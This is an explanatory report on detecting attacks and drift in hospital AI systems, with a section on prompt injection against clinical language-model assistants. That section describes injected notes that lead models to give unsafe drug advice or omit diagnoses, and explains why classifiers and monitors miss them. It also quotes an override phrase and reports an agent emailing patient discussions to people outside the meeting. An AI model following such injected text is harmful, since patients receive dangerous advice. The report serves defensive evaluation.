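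*ML-FSID-FIS* shows how a detector can trade missed attacks for fewer false alarms. It first applies several methods for choosing informative measurements of the traffic and keeps those that the methods agree on, which left three in the final version. It then classifies the traffic with fuzzy rules. Each rule has a fixed suspicion score and applies to a case to some degree. If a rule with a score of 0.9 fits a case to a degree of 0.8, and a rule with a score of 0.1 fits it to a degree of 0.2, the weighted average is

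$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1}{0.8 + 0.2} = 0.74$$

The detector was 93.0% accurate on WUSTL-EHMS-2020, a public dataset from a laboratory test bed. Its precision was 96.3% and its false-alarm rate 0.3%. The paper describes the detection rate as more modest, and the other three figures imply that it was about 50%. At these rates, 1,000 samples would include roughly 135 attacks. The detector would catch about 68 of them and raise about three false alarms on the 865 harmless samples. The accuracy figure is not very informative, because a program that never raised an alarm would be 86.5% accurate on the same data.

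On the same dataset, *Enhancing IDS for the IoMT based on advanced features selection* reports an average accuracy of 99.8% over ten runs of a deep-learning detector. A detector that missed half of the attacks could not score that high, so this one can evidently recognise attacks in this dataset. It may not recognise attacks on another network, where the devices and attackers would be different.

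Other datasets have similar origins. *On-Device Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-Based Intrusion Detection for Secure IoMT* (2026) used MedSec-25, whose creators attached heart, brain and breathing sensors to small, cheap Raspberry Pi computers. They staged an attack in four phases: exploring the network, getting in, spreading to other machines and taking data out. The sequence is closer to a real intrusion than a single burst of hostile traffic, but the network is still an imitation of a hospital's.

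According to *HCAP*, another dataset, CICIoMT2024, covers 25 real devices and 15 simulated ones. A third dataset simulates an intensive care unit with 18 virtual devices. *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things* warns that this simulation lacks the behaviour of physical devices and the manufacturers' own versions of the protocols. A baseline for a real device would capture both. *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026) describes a project that simulated a hospital network with ultrasound and MRI machines.

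*HospNet26* comes from the internal network of Helios, a hospital operator in Germany. It contains statistical summaries of one week of traffic, with separate files for Friday, the weekend and Monday. Researchers could learn a baseline from one part of the week and count how many alarms the rest would trigger. A single week is probably too short to include many firmware updates, new machines or seasonal changes.

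Data like this is hard to collect. *Critical Care, Critical Defense*, a dissertation on detecting attacks in hospitals, draws on a survey of German hospitals and interviews with experts. It found that the main obstacles with medical equipment were vendor restrictions, outdated systems and limited logs. A hospital may therefore have the least information about the devices that most need monitoring.

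### Testing whether a model's answers have changed

A drift test compares a model's recent behaviour with its behaviour in an earlier reference period. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of ways to monitor medical AI, express the comparison as

$$\delta(P_{\mathrm{ref}}, P_{\mathrm{cur}}) > \epsilon$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{cur}}$ are the distributions of the data in the reference period and now. The function $\delta$ measures the difference between them, and $\epsilon$ is the threshold for an alarm. The data can be the model's input images or its outputs. Outputs are often easier to compare, and the test doesn't require the correct diagnoses.

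For a model that either flags a scan or doesn't, the simplest test uses the share of scans it flags. Suppose a model normally flags 12%, a figure the hospital knows accurately from many earlier scans. It then flags 17% of the next 400, or 68 scans instead of the expected 48. If nothing has changed, the share in a batch of 400 varies by chance with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{400}} \approx 0.0162$$

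The gap of 0.05 is about 3.1 standard errors ($0.05 / 0.0162$). Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in 500 batches. Something has probably changed, unless the scans are related in a way that the formula ignores, such as several coming from the same patient.

The test doesn't identify the cause. Guan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change that can affect a model:

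- The inputs change, but the same findings still mean the same disease. This can happen when a model trained on elderly patients starts to receive scans of younger ones.
- The disease becomes more or less common, for example during an outbreak.
- The same findings lead to a different diagnosis, for example because of a new clinical guideline.

An attacker who adds a noise pattern to every scan could also move the share from 12% to 17%.

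A drift test is almost useless against an attack on one patient. If an attacker falsifies one result in 400, the share changes by 0.25 percentage points, or 0.15 standard errors, which disappears in ordinary variation. Larger batches don't solve the problem. With an alarm at three standard errors, the number of falsified results $k$ needed to set it off in a batch of $n$ scans is about

$$k = 3\sqrt{n \times 0.12 \times 0.88}$$

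That gives about 20 results in a batch of 400 and 98 in a batch of 10,000. A smaller percentage change can be detected in the larger batch, but the attacker can falsify more results before anyone notices. An attacker who hides one tumour and invents another doesn't change the share.

Guan and colleagues also suggest monitoring other properties of the answers, such as the model's confidence and the stability of its predictions. These may reveal a broad change even when the number of flagged scans stays the same. They treat single abnormal inputs, including adversarial examples, as a separate problem from drift. To catch those inputs, a hospital needs a detector that examines each image.

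### Narrowing down the cause of a drift alarm

Breaking the total down by scanner, ward or patient group often helps. In the example, suppose 300 of the 400 scans came from the old scanners and the model flagged 36 of them, the usual 12%. The other 100 came from a new scanner, and the model flagged 32 of them, which accounts for the whole increase.

The extra flags still have several possible explanations. The new scanner may be in the emergency department, where more patients are seriously ill, so the flags may be correct. Its images may have a different texture that confuses the model. Someone may also have tampered with it. To tell whether the model has become less accurate, the hospital needs the radiologists' findings for those scans.

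It also helps to rerun the model on a fixed set of stored scans. If a model that should always give the same answer now gives different answers for the same files, the model or its software has changed. If the answers are the same, any change is more likely to be in the new scans or patients. Guidance from the Norwegian Directorate of Health recommends a fixed test set for new versions of a model, and regular security testing even when the hospital has changed nothing, partly to find unauthorised changes. Rerunning the stored scans could reveal altered weights in the model's memory, but probably not a backdoor.

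Changes at the supplier can matter too. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4 the same questions from a radiology training exam twice, several months apart. Its answers differed 25.5% of the time. Some of that may be random variation, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time, but a change in the patients can't explain it because the questions were identical.

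### Do drift alarms coincide with worse accuracy?

A drift alarm and a loss of accuracy can occur separately. During an outbreak, a good model should flag more scans, and this correct behavior would trigger a drift alarm. After guidelines change, the scans and the model's answers may look the same as before even though more of the answers are wrong. A test that uses only the model's answers would miss this.

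Whether a model has become worse depends on how the hospital uses it. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients correctly by risk, but their probabilities became less accurate. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk of sepsis, and 20 of them develop it. The model has underestimated their risk by half, even if it ranks these patients correctly against everyone else. This error may hardly matter if doctors use only the ranking, but it matters a lot if they start treatment above a fixed probability.

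A direct check compares the model's answers with what later happened to the patients. In Guan and colleagues' notation, an alarm occurs when

$$m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_{\mathrm{val}}) - \delta_m$$

where $m$ is a measure such as accuracy or AUC, $f$ is the model, $D_t$ is the recent data, $D_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the data from the original validation and $\delta_m$ is the loss the hospital will tolerate. If accuracy was 90% at validation and the hospital tolerates a loss of three points, it should investigate when accuracy falls below 87%. The Norwegian guidance also recommends recording where a model's predictions differ from clinical outcomes. The disadvantage is the delay, because some outcomes take months to become clear.

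Models lose accuracy over time on real patient records. Guan and colleagues describe a study of four models for predicting hospital deaths, using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models remained effective for more than a year after training and then gradually declined. Another study tested five models on records of UK heart operations from 2012 to 2019 and found strong evidence of deterioration, which it linked to changes in the data and in the relative importance of the variables.

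As the review describes them, these studies measured the models' performance, not a drift detector's alarms, so they don't show how often a new scanner, protocol or patient group would set off an alarm, or how many of those alarms would coincide with a loss of accuracy. The AdverX-Ray results suggest that new scanners could often set off alarms, but those detectors examined images, and a visible difference between images doesn't always change a diagnostic model's answers.

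A hospital can make its own estimate from its archive. It would mark the dates of past scanner installations, protocol changes and software updates, run the drift test on the model's outputs from those years, and compare each alarm with the radiologists' findings from the same weeks. If most alarms follow a scanner installation but accuracy stays the same, each new scanner probably needs its own reference period.

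## How are clinical language-model assistants watched?

The monitoring described so far mostly checks numbers, such as pixel values, traffic volumes or the share of scans a model flags. A language-model assistant takes in referral letters, earlier notes and sometimes web pages, and produces prose. Data and instructions reach it as the same kind of text, so no simple filter can separate them. Its errors are also harder to notice. In his Help Net Security interview, Preuveneers points out that a false statement from a language model reads like a plausible clinical sentence, which staff may copy into later notes. If the assistant can draft orders or send messages, an attack can also trigger those actions.

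According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, instructions hidden in notes and web pages are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for assistants already in use. A hospital can check for these hidden instructions at three points.

| Check | What it reads | What it scores | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Each incoming note, letter or web page | How much the text resembles an injection | The document, or the whole task |
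| Knowledge check | The assistant's answer | Whether trusted medical facts support it | The answer, or one statement in it |
| Action monitor | The task and the actions the assistant attempts | Whether the task explains each action | The action |

### How often injections work on medical models

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports the Korean experiments mentioned earlier, and some details differ from the newspaper account. The researchers wrote 12 patient scenarios and ran each one on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, three times with an attack and three times without. Only 108 of the 216 conversations therefore contained injected text, and the attack succeeded in 102 of those (94.4%). Without an attack, the models made the unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108 conversations.

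Some of the injected texts adapted the bad advice to the patient's situation, and others cited invented guidelines or research. The attacks succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Against Claude, six of the 36 attacks failed, including all three that promoted thalidomide to a pregnant patient. The unsafe advice remained two turns later in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%). The figure of more than 80% applies only to GPT-4o-mini and Gemini.

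The success rates given earlier for the larger models rest on only five conversations per model, all of them in the thalidomide scenario.

In all these tests, the injected text was part of the user's message. A line hidden in a referral letter might work more or less often. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, built 9,697 test cases covering both routes, including 582 in which a retrieved document contains an unsafe recommendation. They tested 13 models and found that the rates depended on where the injected text appeared. When it came through a document, more of the resulting failures were moderately harmful rather than severe.

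### Screening text before the assistant reads it

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of harmless and injected text. It scores each incoming document. If the score is above a set threshold, the software either drops the document or stops the task and asks a person. The classifier doesn't need access to the assistant's internals, so a hospital can put one in front of a commercial product.

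The classifier needs to read everything the assistant reads. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists invisible characters, file metadata and images among the places where an attacker can hide instructions. A classifier that receives only the visible text of a letter will miss instructions hidden in these places.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested classifiers on 591 medical exam questions. They added a passage to the end of each patient description that argued for a wrong answer, in eight styles. The table shows results for MDAgents running on the Qwen model. MDAgents is a system in which several copies of a language model can discuss a case. Each figure is the share of correctly answered cases that switched to the attacker's answer.

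| Style of the injected passage | No defence | Prompt Guard 2 | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the model to give a certain answer | 57.6% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Claims that specialists agree on the answer | 38.3% | 38.3% | 32.4% |
| Presents the answer as the logical conclusion | 38.1% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| Imitates an alert from hospital software | 23.9% | 23.9% | 13.8% |
| Cites an invented study | 23.7% | 23.7% | 20.1% |
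| Average of all eight styles | 26.8% | 18.7% | 15.0% |

Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, stopped every attack worded as an instruction but had no effect on the other four styles of attack in the table. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, did only a little better on most of them. A note that the specialist team recommends a certain treatment contains no instruction to detect, and clinicians write such notes every day.

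Having several agents discuss the case didn't reliably help, because they had all read the same injected passage. When MDAgents ran on the Llama model, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and almost two-thirds of cases with one.

### False alarms on ordinary medical language

A classifier that looks for instructions may mistake ordinary clinical notes for attacks. "Stop the previous medication" is a normal sentence in a discharge letter, but it resembles "ignore the previous instructions", a typical phrase in prompt injections. Notes also contain instructions to hold a dose, repeat a test or call the family.

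Developers have known for some time that harmless prompts containing words typical of injections can set off false alarms. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test made up of such prompts, and none of the open-source classifiers it examined got more than 60% of them right, when guessing would get 50%. Newer models do much better on the same test, though a prompt with more of these words can still be more likely to cause a false alarm. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% for prompts with one such word to 10.6% for prompts with three, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma raised no false alarms. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) measured a false-alarm rate of 5.7% for a complete set of defences on harmless retrieved text, mostly where the text contained language that resembled instructions.

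Even a few per cent may be too many. *PromptShield* (2025) tested an early version of Prompt Guard that caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs, and judged that false-alarm rate too high for practical use. The reason is clearer when an assistant has to read several documents for one task. If the classifier flags each harmless document with probability $f$, and the task needs $n$ documents, the chance of at least one false alarm is

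$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

if the alarms are independent. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and 20 notes to summarise, that is 64%. With a rate of 1%, it is still 18%.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how often fifteen classifiers flagged harmless inputs. These inputs were records and confirmations returned to an AI agent by simulated office and customer-service software. Some classifiers flagged none of them, and one flagged over 90%. A classifier called PIGuard gave its highest score to a message confirming a password change. In one set of tests, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless inputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

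A detector that rarely raised false alarms on ordinary prose could still raise many on these outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of the outputs in one simulation and 66.9% in another. Detection rates also depended heavily on the material. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in a benchmark that resembled its training data and 2.1% in one that didn't. The best classifier, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% and 100% in the two simulations. Its developers had trained it on similar kinds of text, though Liu found no overlap between the training data and the test attacks.

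None of these tests used clinical notes, and there seems to be no published false-alarm rate for an injection classifier on real ones. Liu's results suggest that rates measured on emails or office software are a poor guide to the rate on clinical notes. A hospital could estimate its own rate by running a classifier on archived notes and counting the alarms, since nearly all of those notes should be free of injections.

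### Checking the answer against medical facts

A knowledge check examines the assistant's output, so it can catch a false statement whether the cause was an injection, poisoned training data or an ordinary error. One version uses a **knowledge graph**, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". The software breaks the assistant's answer into statements of this kind and looks for each one in the graph. It would flag the statement that metformin treats pneumonia if the graph had no such link.

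In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested this approach by putting false medical information into a popular training dataset (summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that models gave 4.8% more harmful answers when only 0.001% of the training data was replaced. The models' scores on standard benchmarks didn't change.

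The knowledge graph caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and NYU Langone, where the research took place, says it worked in near-real time. The review reports a precision of 81.3% and an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a detection rate of 91.9% and an F1 of 85.7% imply a precision of about 80.3%. With either precision, about one alarm in five was false. For every 100 harmful passages, the knowledge graph would catch about 92 and raise about 22 false alarms. These figures aren't enough to calculate the false-alarm rate, which also depends on how much harmless text the knowledge graph passed.

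A knowledge graph can flag a correct statement about a new treatment because nobody has added that treatment yet. It can also pass a statement that is true in general but wrong for the patient. For example, "Penicillin treats pneumonia" agrees with the graph even if the patient is allergic to penicillin.

### Checking judgements against the patient's findings

The defence that Sakib and colleagues propose compares the notes with the individual patient. It starts after the assistant has given an answer:

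1. A small language model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model decides whether any judgement in the record supports the assistant's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks every judgement against the findings and its own medical knowledge.
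4. The software removes the unsupported judgements, and the assistant answers again.

In one example, a newborn exposed to HIV should receive preventive treatment with zidovudine. An injected note claims an expert consensus for reassurance instead, and the assistant follows it. Given the note separately, alongside the baby's findings, the checking model rejects it. In most of the other successful attacks, models that had followed an injection also rejected it when they had to check it separately.

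For MDAgents on Qwen, this check cut the success rate of the expert-consensus note from 38.3% to 5.3%, and the average for all eight styles from 26.8% to 3.7%. It was less effective than Prompt Guard 2 against passages that gave orders, 9.1% of which still worked, so the two methods may be worth combining. An attacker who could rewrite the passage after seeing each answer had much higher success rates, from 27% to 35%.

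The check intervened on about 1% of records without injected text and changed 0.2% of correct answers. It also removed some useful notes. When the researchers added a true expert opinion to each case, accuracy rose from 89% to 98% without the check, but reached only 93% with it. The losses were mostly on questions the model couldn't answer by itself, where a specialist's opinion is most valuable. The test records were short exam cases, whereas real records are longer and spread over many notes. The method also doesn't verify the findings in a record, so it would accept a falsified blood test.

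### Attacks that leave something out

Both kinds of knowledge check look for false claims, so they miss harmful answers that contain none, such as a summary that omits a tumour because of an injection.

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, tested whether a model's internal state reveals such an attack. They gave 50 real discharge letters to Gemma-3-27B, an open model that reads text and images, and asked for summaries or drug recommendations. As Gemma wrote each word, a second model translated its internal values into plain language. A third model, without access to the original letter, then checked either that translation or the answer for signs of manipulation.

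The researchers disguised the instructions they hid in the letters as a prescribing note or as a style guide for a reassuring tone. They also hid instructions using control tokens, the special markers that structure a model's input. The table shows how many of the 50 letters the judging model flagged.

| Attack | Delivery | Flagged from internal state | Flagged from answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the disease | Style guide | 49 | 2 |
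| Omit the disease | Control tokens | 45 | 1 |
| Recommend a certain drug | Prescribing note | 39 | 12 |
| Recommend a certain drug | Control tokens | 7 | 0 |
| None | – | 1 | 0–2 |

Two doctors read a sample of the answers and flagged almost none of those that left out a disease. But the comparison puts checking the answers at a disadvantage, because a reader who also had the letter might notice that the tumour was missing.

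The last attack in the table changed the model's behaviour most successfully. The model recommended the attacker's drug for all 50 letters, but monitoring its internal state detected the attack in only seven. On another model, Llama-3.3-70B, the method again caught nearly all the omissions. For the drug attack with control tokens, it flagged six of 50 letters, the same number as without any attack.

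These clean letters are the closest available evidence on false alarms with real clinical text, although the method doesn't screen incoming documents. One false alarm in 50 gives only a rough estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. The method also needs access to the model's internal values, which a hospital usually won't have for a commercial assistant.

### Comparing actions with the task

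When an assistant can take actions, a monitor can check those actions, which are more definite than prose. For example, a doctor's request for a summary of a referral letter doesn't authorize the assistant to email the patient's record to an outside address. A simple monitor could list the permitted actions for each type of task and block all others.

A more flexible method is MELON, which Sakib and colleagues mention but didn't test. It flags actions that stay the same when the user's request is hidden. In the example, the monitor would run the assistant again on the letter without the doctor's request. If the assistant still tries to send the email, the instruction to send it must have come from the letter, and the monitor can block it.

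This should work less well when the attacker changes how the assistant carries out a legitimate task. Suppose the doctor asks for a draft prescription and an injected note causes the assistant to double the dose. Without the doctor's request, the assistant probably wouldn't draft a prescription, so the two runs would differ and the monitor would raise no alarm.

Liu's experiments point to a similar weakness in a related method. Liu gave two general-purpose language models the user's request and one piece of incoming text, and prompted them to classify whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they caught 54% to 78% of injections in the simulated office and customer-service tasks, where most attacks were meant to trigger an action. In a separate benchmark, one of the two models caught over 60% of attacks involving harmful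 code but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. An attack that makes the assistant leave a pneumothorax out of a summary is of the second kind. None of the tasks was clinical. Liu used only one wording of the classification prompt, which asked about actions, so a different wording might do better.

Preuveneers recommends controlling what the model does as well as what users can see, and logging whether the clinician or the model wrote each entry. The log would let staff find every note and order the assistant had produced since the injected letter arrived, though it wouldn't stop an attack.

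### AI agents that nobody approved

A hospital can monitor only the assistants it knows about. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, reports a survey of 250 people responsible for security or AI strategy in healthcare. Of these, 72% said AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. For agents specifically, 28% said their organisation had them in production and another 44% were testing them. The figure for unapproved deployment covers any AI tool, so it doesn't show how many hospitals have unapproved agents that can act on patient records. Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, sells digital security and so has an interest in the results.

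The article also describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an Otter transcription agent joined a meeting of hospital doctors through a recurring calendar invitation and transcribed their discussion of seven patients. The agent then emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. An injection classifier would have found nothing, because there was no attack.

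The network baselines described in the previous section might reveal an unapproved agent, for example if a ward computer starts sending large amounts of text to an AI company's servers. The baselines would be less useful if many staff already use that company's approved products. Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, suggests giving each agent credentials that work only for a particular task and a limited time. That would restrict agents that log in to the hospital's systems, but not one like the agent in Ontario, which needed only a calendar invitation.

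## How many of the alarms would be false?

Every kind of detector described so far can raise alarms on harmless cases. The noise test for medical images, for example, caught 94.8% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images. Even at that low rate, nearly all the alarms will be false if clean images vastly outnumber altered ones, as they presumably do in most hospitals.

### From rates to numbers of alarms

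Suppose that one image in 100,000 is an attack. Nobody has measured the real base rate, and there is little to estimate it from because no attack on a model in patient care has been confirmed.

Among 100,000 images there is then one attack, which the detector has a 94.8% chance of catching. That makes 0.95 true alarms on average. The other 99,999 images produce 0.03 × 99,999, or about 3,000 false alarms. The precision is 0.95 divided by 3,001, or 0.03%, so only about one alarm in 3,200 is real. For any base rate $b$, detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the formula is

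$$\text{precision} = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of all images that are attacks and raise an alarm. The bottom is that share plus the share of all images that are harmless and raise an alarm. The table changes only the assumed base rate.

| Assumed base rate | Attacks per 100,000 images | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 47,400 | 1,500 | 96.9% |
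| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 948 | 2,970 | 24.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 95 | 2,997 | 3.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.95 | 3,000 | 0.03% |

The top row is close to the mix of attacked and clean images in many laboratory tests, where researchers attack a copy of each clean image. The same detector looks excellent in that row and nearly useless in the bottom row.

An alarm still carries some information. In the bottom row, an image that raises one is about 32 times as likely to be an attack as an image picked at random, but the chance is still only about one in 3,000. If there is no alarm, the chance of an attack falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 1.9 million, which matters little because it was already so low.

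For half the alarms to be real, true and false alarms must be equally common. At a base rate of one in 100,000, that requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000, roughly 3,000 times lower than 3%. A better detection rate would hardly help, since catching every attack would only raise the average number of true alarms per attack from 0.95 to 1.

A hospital that takes 500 images a day would get about 15 false alarms daily and, on the same assumption, one attack every 200 days. At five minutes per alarm, checking them would take 75 minutes a day. The hospital could probably find the time, but the person checking would typically dismiss thousands of false alarms before seeing an attack.

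### Axelsson's argument about computer break-ins

Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied it to programs that monitor computers for signs of a break-in. In the paper's opening example, one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test for it is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

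Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that together write a million log records a day. If an average intrusion affects ten records, the day's log contains 100,000 events of that size. Axelsson assumed that two of them were intrusions.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
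| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% makes little difference, but a false-alarm rate 100 times higher makes the detector useless. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a longer version of the paper published in 2000, compared the requirement of one in 100,000 with published test results. Several systems had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Some detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to the requirement, but Axelsson doubted the results would hold elsewhere. In the largest evaluation, the attacks in the final test differed from those the developers had seen beforehand, but the harmless traffic apparently didn't, so new kinds of harmless activity had little chance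 to cause false alarms.

Axelsson called the underlying probabilities subjective, and the base rate for medical images is even more of a guess. But even if attacks made up one in 1,000 images rather than one in 100,000, 97% of the noise test's alarms would still be false.

### Why the published tests are too small

A test can't demonstrate a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 with a few thousand images, even if the detector makes no mistakes. If the true false-alarm rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms among $n$ independent harmless images is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

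$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The table applies this to the three image sets Ma and colleagues used to test their detectors, and to a much larger hypothetical set.

| Test set | Images | Upper limit after no false alarms | False alarms still possible per 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 107 | 2.8% | 2,800 |
| Chest X-rays | 1,677 | 0.18% | 180 |
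| Retinal photographs | 2,129 | 0.14% | 140 |
| Imaginary set | 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

These limits are the best the three sets could have supported. Ma and colleagues reported AUCs but no false-alarm rates, and they used only images that the diagnostic model had classified correctly, so they tested somewhat fewer harmless images than the full sets contain. Even after a perfect result on the retinal photographs, the true rate could be as high as 140 false alarms per 100,000 images. At a base rate of one attack per 100,000 images, precision could then be below 1%.

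A hospital could run a larger test on its own archive by treating every stored image as harmless, which is reasonable if attacks are rare. But a hospital that produces 500 images a day would need 600 days to collect 300,000, and several images of the same patient provide less evidence than the same number from different patients. After the hospital replaces a scanner, the old images may no longer show how the detector will behave on new ones.

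### A high AUC can hide hundreds of false alarms

Subtracting the AUC from 100% gives the average share of harmless images that score higher than an attacked one, with ties counted as half. If the AUC is 99% and there is one attack among 100,000 images, an average of about 1,000 harmless images will score higher than the attack. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would flag them too.

The chest X-ray results from Ma and colleagues show how much small differences in AUC matter. Against the single-step FGSM attack, the kernel-density detector had an AUC of 99.29%, which means that on average about 710 of every 100,000 harmless images would score as more suspicious than an attacked one. The full-feature detector had an AUC of 99.97%, which lowers that number to about 30. The estimate of 30 is very uncertain, because 0.03% of 1,677 images is only about half an image.

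Because AUC is an average, two detectors can have the same AUC even if their errors are spread differently. One might rank most attacks above every harmless image but a few attacks far down the list, while the other might rank every attack below a few harmless images. To choose a threshold, a hospital needs to know the detection rate at a false-alarm rate it can tolerate.

### What a higher threshold gives up

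The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska used a threshold of two standard deviations. If the noise test's results follow a bell curve, that should flag about 5% of clean images, which is not far from the 3.0% they observed. A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would need a threshold of about 4.4 standard deviations.

In the earlier example, where the standard deviation was 0.05, the threshold would rise from 0.10 to 0.22. The detector would still catch the attacked X-ray whose probability of pneumonia jumped by 0.77, but it would miss attacks that moved the probability by 0.15.

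This calculation probably makes the trade-off look better than it is. Blurred or badly positioned images can produce extreme scores more often than a bell curve predicts, and the tests were too small to show whether they do. A small change in the threshold can also greatly change the number of false alarms. Roelofs, Barbaro and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Harmony in the Noise*, tested a points system for finding compromised computers at a large bank. At a threshold of 8.5 points, the system raised five false alarms but caught only 259 of 592 attacks. Lowering the threshold to 8.0 produced hundreds of false alarms.

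Another option is to monitor only the images on which the diagnostic model is confident. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tried something similar, using only the 429 of their 624 chest X-rays for which the model's original answer was close to the correct one. The false-alarm rate fell to 1.8%, and the detection rate was 98.0%. That would still mean 1,800 false alarms per 100,000 monitored images, and almost a third of the X-rays would go unchecked. A hospital also couldn't select images this way, because it would need to know the correct diagnosis and what the model would have said before the attack.

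### Do two detectors help?

A hospital could run two detectors and act only when both raise an alarm. Suppose each has a detection rate of 94.8% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, and their errors are independent. Both would flag 0.09% of harmless images (3% of 3%), or about 90 false alarms per 100,000 images instead of 3,000. The chance of catching the one attack would fall to 90%, and precision would rise to about 1%. If a third independent detector with the same rates also had to agree, there would be about three false alarms, the detection rate would be 85%, and precision would reach 24%.

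Independence is a strong assumption, however. If a blurred X-ray has unusual features inside the diagnostic model, the model's answer may also change when someone adds noise to the image, so two detectors that rely on the same model may both flag it. If the second detector flags half of the harmless images that the first one flags, 1,500 false alarms remain.

Detectors that use different kinds of data, such as image features and network traffic, are less likely to make the same mistakes. But if both must react before an alarm is raised, an attack has to leave traces in both kinds of data, and a forged scan sent from the usual machine leaves none in the traffic. Raising an alarm when either detector reacts would avoid this problem but produce nearly twice as many false alarms as a single detector.

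Roelofs and colleagues trained a program to combine evidence from four security systems with records of employees' web use. Each case was one employee's activity on one day. In validation, the program caught all 592 attacks and raised only two false alarms among 11,123 harmless cases, so its precision was 99.7%.

Attacks made up 5% of that validation set. At a base rate of one in 100,000, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms for each attack, and precision would be about 5%. The 592 attacks were also mostly artificial. The researchers had only 12 real examples, all from authorized attacks by the bank's own staff, and generated 2,940 more from those. They did this before splitting the data into training and validation sets, so the validation attacks may have closely resembled the training ones.

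A separate test used four days of data from a real exercise on one computer. The program missed the attackers on the first two days, when they were mostly looking around, and caught them on the last two. The bank's four security systems had raised about 1,600 alerts a day during that month. Roelofs and colleagues report that the combined program typically raises two or three a day in regular use. That leaves far fewer alerts to check, even if most are harmless.

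### Waiting for a cluster of alarms

A hospital could wait until several alarms come from the same scanner instead of checking every one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a related compromise for computer networks, called waiting-time policies, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

Suppose the hospital divides a scanner's images into batches of 100 and investigates only if the detector flags at least ten images in a batch. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, an ordinary batch has three false alarms on average. If false alarms are independent, only about one in 1,150 ordinary batches would have ten or more. Over 100,000 images, the hospital would carry out about one false investigation instead of investigating 3,000 false alarms.

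If an attacker adds noise to every image from the scanner, about 95 of the 100 images in the batch should raise alarms. But an attack on one patient adds at most one alarm, and the chance that the batch then reaches the ten needed for an investigation is about 0.3%. The attacker would have to alter about eight images before an investigation became more likely than not. Waiting for clusters of alarms therefore removes nearly all protection against attacks on individual patients.

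It also doesn't get rid of the false alarms caused by harmless changes such as new scanner software, because those changes tend to affect many images at once.

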